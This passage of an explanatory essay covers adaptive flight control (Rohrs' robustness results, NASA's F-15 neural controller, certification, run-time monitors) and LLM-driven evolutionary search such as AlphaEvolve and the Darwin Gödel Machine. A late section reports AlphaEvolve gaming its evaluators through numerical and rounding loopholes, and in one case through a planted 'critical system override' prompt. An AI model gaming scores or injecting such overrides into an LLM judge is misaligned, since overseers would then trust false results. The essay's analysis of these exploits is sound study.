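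The designers of the MIT rule, which has a similar form, had no such proof. Here the proof determines the adjustment law.

### How a small hum can break the guarantee

The proof assumes that the aircraft's equation has exactly this form, that a is constant, that the sensors are perfect, and that the control acts immediately and with known strength. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, point out that the more general proofs make a similar assumption, that the designer knows the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between a control input and its effect. Real aircraft bend and their actuators lag, so every model omits some of the aircraft's behavior at high enough frequencies.

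Suppose the control surface in the example lags its command by about an eighth of a second, and the designer ignored this. Engineers write this lag as 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which Rohrs and colleagues used in a well-known simulation. Without the lag, the aircraft is stable for any θ above 1, but with it, θ must also stay below about 17.4, according to a standard stability test. The correct value, 3, is well within this range.

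Now suppose the aircraft is flying straight with no commands, while electrical hum adds a ripple of size 0.1 to the roll sensor at 60 cycles per second. The aircraft barely responds to anything so fast. The reference model's output is zero, so x and e both contain the same ripple, and the adjustment law multiplies the ripple by itself. A square is never negative, so θ can only rise. With γ at 2, it rises by an average of 0.01 per second and goes from 3 to 17.4 in 24 minutes. The aircraft then starts to oscillate, which makes θ rise faster.

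Rohrs and colleagues proved that the adjustment mechanism in such controllers has infinite gain, so a steady oscillation of fixed size can push a setting up without limit. A disturbance of any frequency can do this, even a constant one. A pilot's command can do it too, if it contains a frequency at which the real aircraft can't match the model. The error and the aircraft's motion then oscillate at the same frequency, and the setting drifts unless the average of their product is zero. That average is ½AC cos φ, where A and C are the amplitudes of the two oscillations and φ is the phase lag between them.

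Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in 1983 that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs. In the journal version (1985), they limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published, and accepted that sufficiently varied commands might overcome some of the problems. But the commands have to vary at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and the amount of modelling error this variation can compensate for may be extremely small.

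Engineers now use several remedies. A dead zone turns learning off when the error is small. Leakage continually pulls the settings back towards a chosen value. Projection keeps a setting within fixed limits, so if the designers know that a lies between 0 and 5, the hum can't push θ beyond 5. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that a form of projection gives robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose full state can be measured. In the 2018 conference slides *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, Nguyen notes that such bounds make the aircraft follow commands less accurately.

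### NASA's F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested learning controllers on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The project began with a neural network that was trained on the ground and estimated how the aircraft responds to its controls. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reported on a network that learned during flight but did not yet steer the aircraft. In 2006, a second-generation network adjusted the controls as it learned in flight.

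The second-generation controller had a conventional part, which compared the aircraft with a reference model and corrected the difference. The network added its own corrections to roll, pitch and yaw. It was simple by today's standards, since each correction was a sum of inputs multiplied by adjustable weights. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, gives a learning rule that multiplies the error by each input, as in the one-variable example, and adds a term to limit the weights' growth. A Lyapunov proof showed that the tracking error and weights would stay bounded. The engineers also put fixed limits on the weights and added dead zones, set at 120% of the errors they saw during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator.

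The project simulated two kinds of failure in flight. One froze the left stabilator, half of the movable tail that controls pitch and roll. The other altered the movement of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings that normally move with the aircraft's angle to the airflow to keep it stable. Software multiplied that movement by a number below 1, sometimes negative, which made the aircraft less stable.

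Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). With the frozen stabilator, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, report these ratings for holding a precise position:

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
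| Its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from normal | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from normal | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from normal | B | 3 | 4 in both |

The network therefore brought no consistent improvement, and pilot B twice found that the aircraft handled much worse in roll. He had experienced pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and the two sustain the oscillation.

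Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, traced the problem by putting the weights recorded in flight into a model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. One weight, which fed roll information into the pitch control, accounted for most of the strange roll response. Raising another weight would have corrected this serious fault, but that weight had a dead zone to keep the network from learning from trivial errors, and the roll errors were too small to get past it, even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would help, but could make the system too sensitive.

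Results were better when the engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how far the strength of the pitch control could fall before the aircraft became unstable. Converted from decibels to percentages, the margins were:

| Canard multiplier | Margin with network off | Margin with network on |
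|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |

These figures were calculated by holding the weights at their average values during a test manoeuvre, although in reality the weights kept changing. When a pilot repeated the manoeuvre with the largest of these failures, the weights moved further and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the strength of the control kept rising, and Bosworth warns that this could eventually set off vibrations in the structure. The network did not measure its own stability margin, so it could not respond to a shrinking margin until oscillations began.

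### Limits on the F-15's network

The network ran on a single computer without a backup, and the engineers' main worry was that a fault would suddenly drive a control surface to its limit and hold it there. Their first monitor turned the network off if any of several measurements, such as acceleration, crossed a preset limit. In a simulation of such a fault, Larson and colleagues found that the monitor turned the network off at 6 g (six times the acceleration of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. With a similar fault in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor left the network on.

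They therefore designed a "floating limiter" that watches the network's command instead of the aircraft's response:

1. A window surrounds the current command, and the network may change its command as fast as it likes within it.
2. The window slowly moves to centre itself on the command, so the network can still make large, gradual corrections for a damaged aircraft.
3. If the command pushes against the edge of the window, the limiter slows it to the window's speed and tells the network to stop learning.
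4. If the command stays at the edge too long (a tenth of a second in pitch), the conventional controller takes over.

In the same pitch simulation, the floating limiter held the acceleration to about 2.3 g. The engineers tested it by inserting a fault at every half-second of each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They ruled out any test condition that would load the structure beyond 80% of its design limit, unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs showed the condition was safe. In flight, the limiter occasionally disengaged the network during aggressive manoeuvres, but not when pilots used normal technique.

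### What the F-15 tests taught

Pilots adapt too, which makes an adaptive controller hard to evaluate. Pilot A gave the first frozen-stabilator failure a rating of 5 and later gave the same failure a 3, with the network off both times. In formation flight, the pilots had unconsciously started moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing in guest pilots who have not practised on smaller failures.

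The conventional part of the controller could also handle much of the damage by itself, which made it hard to tell how much the network contributed. The canard failures were less severe in flight than in the simulator, and the project tried only a small subset of the system's roughly 450 possible test configurations.

The adaptive controller was meant to cope with failures nobody had foreseen, but engineers had to do a lot of tuning in the simulator before its network worked well across the F-15's flight conditions. Bomben and colleagues acknowledge that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure." Good results on the failures used for tuning are weak evidence that the controller will handle others.

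### Why certification fits badly

Airliners already use a limited kind of adaptation called gain scheduling. Engineers work out settings for many combinations of speed, altitude and configuration, and the flight computer looks up the right ones. Each set is fixed, so engineers can test it in advance. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains that gain scheduling doesn't work for damage, because there are infinitely many ways to damage an aircraft.

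In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies flight software. Its accepted standard at the time was DO-178B, which describes how developers should specify, write and test software. Jacklin reviewed 25 items the standard requires and judged that six, not including source code, would be harder to supply for adaptive software. Four concerned requirements, performance, verification plans and test cases, and the other two were records of the software's life cycle and the plan for certification. For example, a requirement such as "regain control after damage" has no obvious pass mark, and without one, nobody can say which tests would be enough.

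Some developers argued that adaptive software could meet every item in the standard with existing methods. Jacklin agreed that they could write the necessary documents, but said the standard provides no measure of whether those documents are adequate. Certifiers usually judge that by comparison with earlier approvals, and no learning controller had been approved.

The FAA later published *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA and Honeywell researchers, with a notice that it was not FAA policy. The researchers point out that safety assurance assumes people can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates, and that continuing adaptation can violate this assumption. They found it extremely difficult to say how the standard applies to adaptive systems in general, but possible for a particular design. They recommended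 starting with the safety of the whole system instead of its software alone. Rice's theorem does not rule out checks on a particular design.

In 2018, Nguyen reported that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace. One obstacle was that a Lyapunov proof doesn't show how close a system is to instability. Conventional controllers have stability margins that certifiers can compare with a required value. In the one-variable example, the proof holds for every learning speed γ, and a larger γ tightens the limit on the error. But Nguyen shows that faster learning can reduce the delay a controller can tolerate.

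### How a run-time monitor works

When engineers can't verify everything a controller might learn, they can add a run-time monitor. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach run-time assurance. In one version, the monitor switches between a complex controller and a simple backup.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 150 metres. A monitor that switches to the backup only when the aircraft reaches 150 metres has the same fault as the F-15's first monitor. If the aircraft is descending at 40 metres per second and the backup can slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second, the aircraft needs 40²/(2 × 5) = 160 metres to level off, so it would hit the ground.

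The monitor therefore needs a safe set, which contains every state from which the backup can still prevent a violation. With altitude h, minimum altitude h₀, descent speed v and the backup's deceleration b, a descending aircraft is in the safe set if

h − h₀ − v²/(2b) ≥ 0

The monitor also has to allow for the time until its next check, so it leaves the complex controller in charge only if every state that controller could reach before then is still in the safe set. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, and the complex controller can increase the descent rate by at most 5 metres per second every second. An aircraft descending at 40 metres per second could lose 8.1 metres before the next check and be descending at 41 metres per second. The backup would then need 168.1 metres, so the monitor must switch to it below 150 + 8.1 + 168.1 = 326.2 metres.

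With a steady descent of 40 metres per second, the checks go like this:

| Time | Altitude | Switching altitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 338 m | 326.2 m | complex controller continues |
| 0.2 seconds | 330 m | 326.2 m | complex controller continues |
| 0.4 seconds | 322 m | 326.2 m | backup takes over and levels off at 162 m |

If the aircraft is in the safe set at one check, either the complex controller can't take it out before the next check, or the backup takes over and keeps it in. The same is true at every later check, so an aircraft that starts in the safe set is guaranteed to stay there, whatever the complex controller has learned.

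Rowanhill and colleagues focus on a smoother version, a filter that passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. In the example, it would gradually make the descent shallower instead of suddenly handing over to the backup. They examined how this filter could help a neural network meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. Their argument still requires evidence that the models of the aircraft, its sensors, its delays and outside disturbances are accurate enough.

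### When the safe set is wrong

A monitor can work as designed and still let an aircraft crash if the safe set is wrong. This is a failure of validation, not a fault in the monitor's code. Suppose ice or damage reduces the backup's deceleration from 5 to 4 metres per second squared. Levelling off from 40 metres per second then takes 200 metres, so the aircraft that switched at 322 metres sinks to 122 metres, well below its limit. An altimeter that reads 50 metres too high, or a hill missing from the map, would cause a similar failure.

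The monitor also protects only against the hazards its designers included, as Rowanhill and colleagues state explicitly for their filter. An altitude limit does not prevent a collision with another aircraft, and adding a second limit can create a conflict, for example if the other aircraft is directly above. The designers have to show that the monitor can satisfy all the limits together. Making the safe set smaller leaves more room for error but causes more unnecessary interventions.

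Damage is a main reason for using learning controllers, but it also makes it harder to provide a backup for them. On the F-15, the failures were simulated, so the pilot could disengage the network and fly a healthy aircraft with a conventional controller. A truly damaged aircraft might have no simple backup that can fly it.

Another kind of monitor estimates whether the network is reliable. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed one for the F-15 that calculates a range of uncertainty around the network's output. When a canard failed in simulation, the range widened, then narrowed as the network adapted. The monitor could warn a pilot that the network is still learning, but a narrow range doesn't show that the aircraft handles well.

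### Bounded adaptation on a rocket

NASA chose an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System, the large rocket in its Moon programme. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the design borrows ideas from the X-15, even though the X-15's own adaptive controller played a part in the aircraft's fatal accident.

The rocket keeps a conventional controller, and the adaptation can only multiply its output by a single number between fixed limits. The number rises if the rocket departs too far from a reference model, and falls if the control signal contains oscillations that suggest the controller is making the structure vibrate or the fuel slosh. Otherwise it drifts back towards 1, which leaves the conventional controller's output unchanged.

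This leaves much less to verify than the F-15's sets of weights. If the limits were a half and two, for instance, engineers could use ordinary methods to check the controller at both limits and at points in between. Those checks treat the number as fixed, so engineers would still need simulations in which it changes during flight. The narrow range also restricts what the adaptation can do. With those limits, it could not save a rocket that needed three times the normal control. The rocket first flew in November 2022, but a normal flight tests this feature only lightly, because it is meant to do very little unless something goes wrong.

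### Aviation regulators and continuing adaptation

Regulators have begun with systems that finish learning before release. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and plans to deal with the fixed kind first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning similarly covers models trained before use and leaves learning in operation for later. The two documents don't ban continuing adaptation, but they give manufacturers no way to get it approved.

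## Evolution with neural networks and language models, 2017 to 2026

The learning network on NASA's F-15 had few enough weights for engineers to study them one at a time. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights, and evolution strategies have trained some of these networks. Since 2023, researchers have also used trained language models to write mutations for evolving programs, some of which are AI agents.

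### Training a network by perturbing its weights

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. In each round, their method copies the network many times, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores every copy on a whole game or walk. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that did well:

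θ ← θ + α(Z₁ε₁ + … + Zₙεₙ)/n

Here θ is the list of weights, εᵢ is the noise for copy i, Zᵢ is that copy's score after rescaling, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a network has only two weights and the method tests four copies. The scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 2.24, so subtracting 6 from each score and dividing by 2.24 gives the Zᵢ values in the last column.

| Noise on first weight | Noise on second weight | Score | Rescaled score |
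|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 9 | 1.34 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 7 | 0.45 |
| −0.6 | −1.0 | 5 | −0.45 |
| −0.8 | 0.3 | 3 | −1.34 |

Multiplying each noise value by its rescaled score and averaging gives 0.72 for the first weight and −0.02 for the second. With α at 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.07 and the second hardly changes. This is because both good copies had a higher first weight and both bad copies had a lower one, while the second weight had no clear relation to the score.

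Unlike CMA-ES, the method doesn't learn the shape of the cloud, so it needs no covariance matrix. It is also easy to divide among many computers. If each computer has the others' random seeds, it can recreate their noise and has to send only its own score, rather than a number for every weight as in ordinary gradient training. With 1,440 parallel processes, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes.

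On Atari, an hour of this training used about as much computation as a day of A3C, a reinforcement learning method. It did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28. On most games it needed 3 to 10 times as much play to match A3C, but less computation for each move. Some of the humanoids learned to walk sideways or backwards, which never happened with the reinforcement learning method used for comparison.

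Reinforcement learning usually varies the actions instead of the weights, and must then estimate which actions contributed to the score. The same problem arose when MENACE lost a game. The random error in a basic estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. Evolution strategies avoid this growth in error because each copy's weights stay fixed throughout the task and the copy gets one score at the end. They are therefore most attractive for long tasks where the reward comes late.

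### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies of the model per round. Few people had expected this to work. By the earlier estimate for the round bowl, a search with a billion variables would need 28 billion evaluations to get a thousand times closer to the bottom.

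Salimans and colleagues had argued that the difficulty of the search depends on the problem, not on the number of weights. For example, a network that receives every input twice has twice as many weights, but its task is no harder. Something similar probably applies to a language model that has already learned a lot about language and arithmetic. Many small changes to its weights may improve it on a particular task, so the search doesn't need to get every weight right.

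Qiu and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared their method with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved and, for reinforcement learning, gives only the best result for each model.

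| Model | Before fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

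The comparison was fair to reinforcement learning in one important respect, because the researchers tuned its settings separately for each model but used the same evolution settings throughout. But it covered only one kind of puzzle and fairly small models, so it doesn't show that evolution strategies would do better on other tasks or at the scale of the leading models.

Qiu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning tends to exploit flaws in the score unless the designer adds a penalty, while models trained with their method behaved reasonably. They think this is because an evolution strategy improves the average score of many models with slightly different weights, instead of the score of a single model. That would help against an exploit that needs very precise weights, since most of the models would miss it, but not much against an easy one. For example, if a score rewards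 short answers and a model learns to reply to everything with one word, models with slightly different weights will probably give the same reply.

### Keeping the best of each kind

An evolutionary search can lose useful variety, as happened on the Royal Road. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which prevents this by making candidates compete only with others of the same kind. The user chooses some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell stores an elite, the best candidate found so far whose features fall within that cell (Mouret, 2018, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*).

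The algorithm picks an elite, mutates it, and measures the child's score and features. The child enters the matching cell if that cell is empty or the child beats its elite. Suppose the candidates are programs and the only feature is length:

| Length | Elite's score | New candidate's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 60 | new candidate becomes the elite |
| Medium | 70 | none | elite stays |
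| Long | 65 | 62 | new candidate is dropped |

The short program with a score of 60 survives, although the long one with 62 does not. The short program may later prove a better starting point than the current top scorer. The finished grid also shows what each kind of design can achieve, and a robot whose usual gait stops working can search the grid for another. Mouret notes that filling the grid takes many evaluations.

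### A language model as the source of mutations

Random changes to a program's text usually stop it running, but a language model trained on code can propose purposeful changes that leave the program able to run. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used such a model in 2023 to find better ways of packing items into bins and new solutions to the cap set problem, which concerns arranging points so that no three lie in a line. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, followed in May 2025.

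Both systems usually search for a program that produces the answer rather than for the answer itself. A chessboard pattern shows why this can help. The pattern has no obvious structure when written as a list of 64 black and white squares, but a program can produce it with one rule, which colours a square black if its row and column numbers add up to an even number. Changing the rule to "if its row number is even" turns the pattern into stripes and flips exactly 32 squares. A search that flips each square with probability 1/64 has a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁸ of making the same change in one step.

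Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works like this:

1. The user supplies a program that runs, however crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores.
2. The system takes a parent program from its database, along with some other programs as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs, their scores and any advice from the user into a prompt.
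4. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
5. The system applies the edits and scores the new program, starting with easy tests so that bad programs drop out cheaply.
6. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop starts again.

The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", populations that evolve separately. The original version of the system used two language models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) found that runs using only the stronger model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a weaker one. The paper suggests that the weaker model's ideas, although worse on average, add variety.

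AlphaEvolve can handle much larger programs than FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
| Model outputs needed | millions | thousands |
| Scores | one | several at once |

Calling a language model is slow compared with scoring a simple object, so Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for objects. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One call to the model can then lead to millions of quick trials. Programs that explore widely tend to score best early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments score best later.

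### What AlphaEvolve found

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels gives 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers and was the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. A larger matrix can be divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and each block can be divided again. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns can be divided six times, so the method needs (48/49)⁶ times as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 12% fewer.

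A search program found the method with 48 multiplications after the language model had improved that program through 15 successive mutations. The mutations changed how the program started, measured its errors and adjusted its numbers.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 equal, non-overlapping spheres to touch a central one of the same size in 11 dimensions; the previous best was 592.

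Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in their larger study. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known answer on 23 and matched it on 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but the team got comparable results in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields.

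Expert help still made a big difference. On one problem, AlphaEvolve could not beat the published record until the researchers gave it code for a known construction. On another, it made little progress until they told it what size of answer was possible, and then it improved at once. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts using AlphaEvolve who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because writing an evaluator is quick, but working out which constraints and scoring rules it needs may take much longer.

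Google uses AlphaEvolve on its own systems. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, report that a better way of scheduling tasks recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of code in Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. That code must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that the Spanner database now writes 20% less surplus data to storage, and that a circuit AlphaEvolve proposed is part of Google's next generation of AI chips. It also reports customers' results, such as delivery routes that are 10.4% more efficient. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't show how many attempts failed.

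### Exact checks and test scores

AlphaEvolve's results differ in how thoroughly anyone can check them. A faster way of multiplying can be checked by algebra. Take the product of two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, which normally needs four multiplications: ac, bd, ad and bc. Three are enough, because

(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd = ad + bc

Multiplying out the left side shows that this holds for every a, b, c and d. The same kind of check works for the 48 multiplications, with many more terms. It doesn't require trusting the language model, the search or a sample of test cases.

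Rounding errors could spoil such a check, since a search that uses decimals may return 0.4999998 where the exact method needs 0.5. The evaluator therefore rounds every number to the nearest whole or half before it tests the method. For the touching spheres, the search produced positions with tiny overlaps, and the researchers showed mathematically that a slight adjustment gives an exact arrangement.

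The most complete example is a set of points containing a line in every direction, called a Kakeya set. Georgiev and colleagues wanted small ones in a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side come back in at the other. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

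points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, another Google system, then produced a proof of the formula, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean for checking. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand. They also discovered that the four-dimensional construction closely resembled one that Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao had already published.

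Engineers can measure how much computing power a scheduling rule recovers, but they can't work out from this how well it will handle next year's tasks.

| Result | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 48 multiplications | algebra, valid for all complex matrices | whether fewer are possible |
| 593 touching spheres | an arrangement and a proof that it can be made exact | whether more fit, up to the proven limit of 868 |
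| Kakeya set in three dimensions | a proof in Lean | whether a smaller set exists |
| Data-centre scheduling | savings measured in use | performance under different workloads |

Even an exact check covers only the stated property. AlphaEvolve can produce a better object but can't prove that it is the best one. Later language models can often write such proofs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results by OpenAI's Astra model alone that settled or advanced long-standing problems.

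### How AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluators

For their first problem, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Mathematicians had proved that no function can score above 0.411, but AlphaEvolve kept getting higher scores. The evaluator estimated areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve produced very irregular functions for which the estimate was badly wrong.

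For example, an evaluator that measures a curve's height only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would miss a spike 100 units high between 0.04 and 0.05, which has an area of 1. The researchers would now allow only functions that are flat within each of a fixed set of intervals. The area is then exactly the sum of the heights times the widths, so the evaluator can't miss a spike. The proven limit of 0.411 exposed the flaw here, but on a problem without such a limit, a false record could be mistaken for a discovery.

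Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, describes a similar exploit in geometry. The team asked for polygons in which every corner is the same distance from four others. Because computers round decimals, the evaluator treated distances as equal if they differed by only a tiny amount. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the distances between them were all nearly zero and counted as equal.

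Tao recommends exact arithmetic, which doesn't round, or interval arithmetic, which calculates a range certain to contain the true value. If the interval for a length is 0.9 to 1.1 and longer is better, a cautious evaluator scores it as 0.9. Intervals work well for proving that one length exceeds another, but they usually can't prove that two lengths are equal, so the polygon problem needs exact arithmetic.

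The team applied the same caution to the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments would miss any passage through a wall between those moments, so the researchers counted only the parts of the sofa they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known shape.

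In another experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote questions for a logic puzzle in which cheaper language models played the characters. Readers commenting on Tao's post noticed that one of the winning questions contained a "critical system override" and an order for the character to tell the truth. It earned a perfect score without solving the puzzle. A prompt can make an evaluator that contains a language model break its own rules, which would not be possible if a fixed program played the character.

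These exploits were easy to recognise once someone looked at the solutions, and each had a specific fix. But Tao writes that designing an evaluator without loopholes took a "non-trivial amount of human effort." People also have to do this work before they rely on the scores, because a search running thousands of programs will probably find a loophole before a person does.

### What the search contributes

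A high score doesn't show which part of the system produced it, so Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded whole searches in a dataset called EvoTrace (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026). It covers 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 steps, and the dataset keeps every program, prompt and score, so researchers can restart a search from any point.

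A median of about 30% of added lines exactly repeated a line deleted earlier in the same family of programs. This share grew during the run in 118 of the 121 runs. A deleted line typically returned about five steps later. Some repeated lines, such as a closing bracket, may be too common to matter, but the steady growth suggests that the language models were increasingly returning to code that had already been discarded. A system could reduce this repetition by showing the model which lines had been deleted earlier.

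Most programs also belonged to branches that died out. The best program was usually only four to six generations removed from the starting one.

To see whether breakthroughs depended on luck, the researchers took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a language model the prompt from each one ten more times. Almost all the resulting programs ran, and in the median case they recovered 0.76 of the original program's score, though they almost never matched its code. Much of the progress therefore came from the prompt, including the earlier programs it contained, and many different programs could have followed from it. An overseer trying to reproduce such a result should expect a similar score from different code.

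Pelleriti and colleagues also checked how much of the gain came from adjusting numbers. They took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical tasks and kept their structure fixed. They then made 24 attempts to find better values for constants such as step sizes, using Bayesian optimisation, an ordinary tuning method that chooses each new attempt based on the results so far. This improved 22 of 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared with the end of the run, the tuned program matched or beat the full search's best score. In one case, tuning reached 0.886, whereas 100 steps of evolution had ended at 0.521.

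The evolutionary search was still of some use, because programs from the middle of a run already contained its earlier ideas. But the later steps seem to have been an inefficient way to adjust constants. When a language model labelled every edit, changes to constants were the most common kind. Changes to a program's structure or efficiency were rarer but more likely to improve its score.

Other work raises the same doubt about elaborate systems. Gideoni and colleagues, cited by Pelleriti and colleagues, found that simple baselines can match complicated evolutionary pipelines. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. A fair test of a new system therefore has to compare it with simpler methods that use the same language model and budget. Otherwise, its results may be due to the model or the number of attempts.

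On the programming tasks, the searches had access only to their scores on public tests, but the contest organisers also had private tests. When the researchers rescored the winning programs on the private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that improvements on the public tests did not carry over. On one problem, one system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. The mathematical results don't have this weakness when their evaluators check the answer exactly, because there are no hidden cases on which a correct construction could fail.

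### When the evolved program is the agent

AlphaEvolve helped to speed up the training of the language models it runs on, but it did not rewrite its own loop. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would change any part of its own code as soon as it had proved that the change was an improvement. Nobody has found a practical way to produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. The value of a new tool, for example, is hard to prove because it depends on how a language model uses it.

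Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and builds an archive of modified versions:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code.
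3. The new agent tries ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it does worse than its parent.
4. Promising agents try more tasks, up to 200, to give a more reliable score.

The language model's weights stay fixed, so only the code around it evolves. Over 80 rounds, the agents learned to view and edit parts of files instead of whole ones, and to try a task several times and choose the best attempt. Two ancestors of the final agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Progress was slower when the researchers removed the archive or had the original agent make all the changes.

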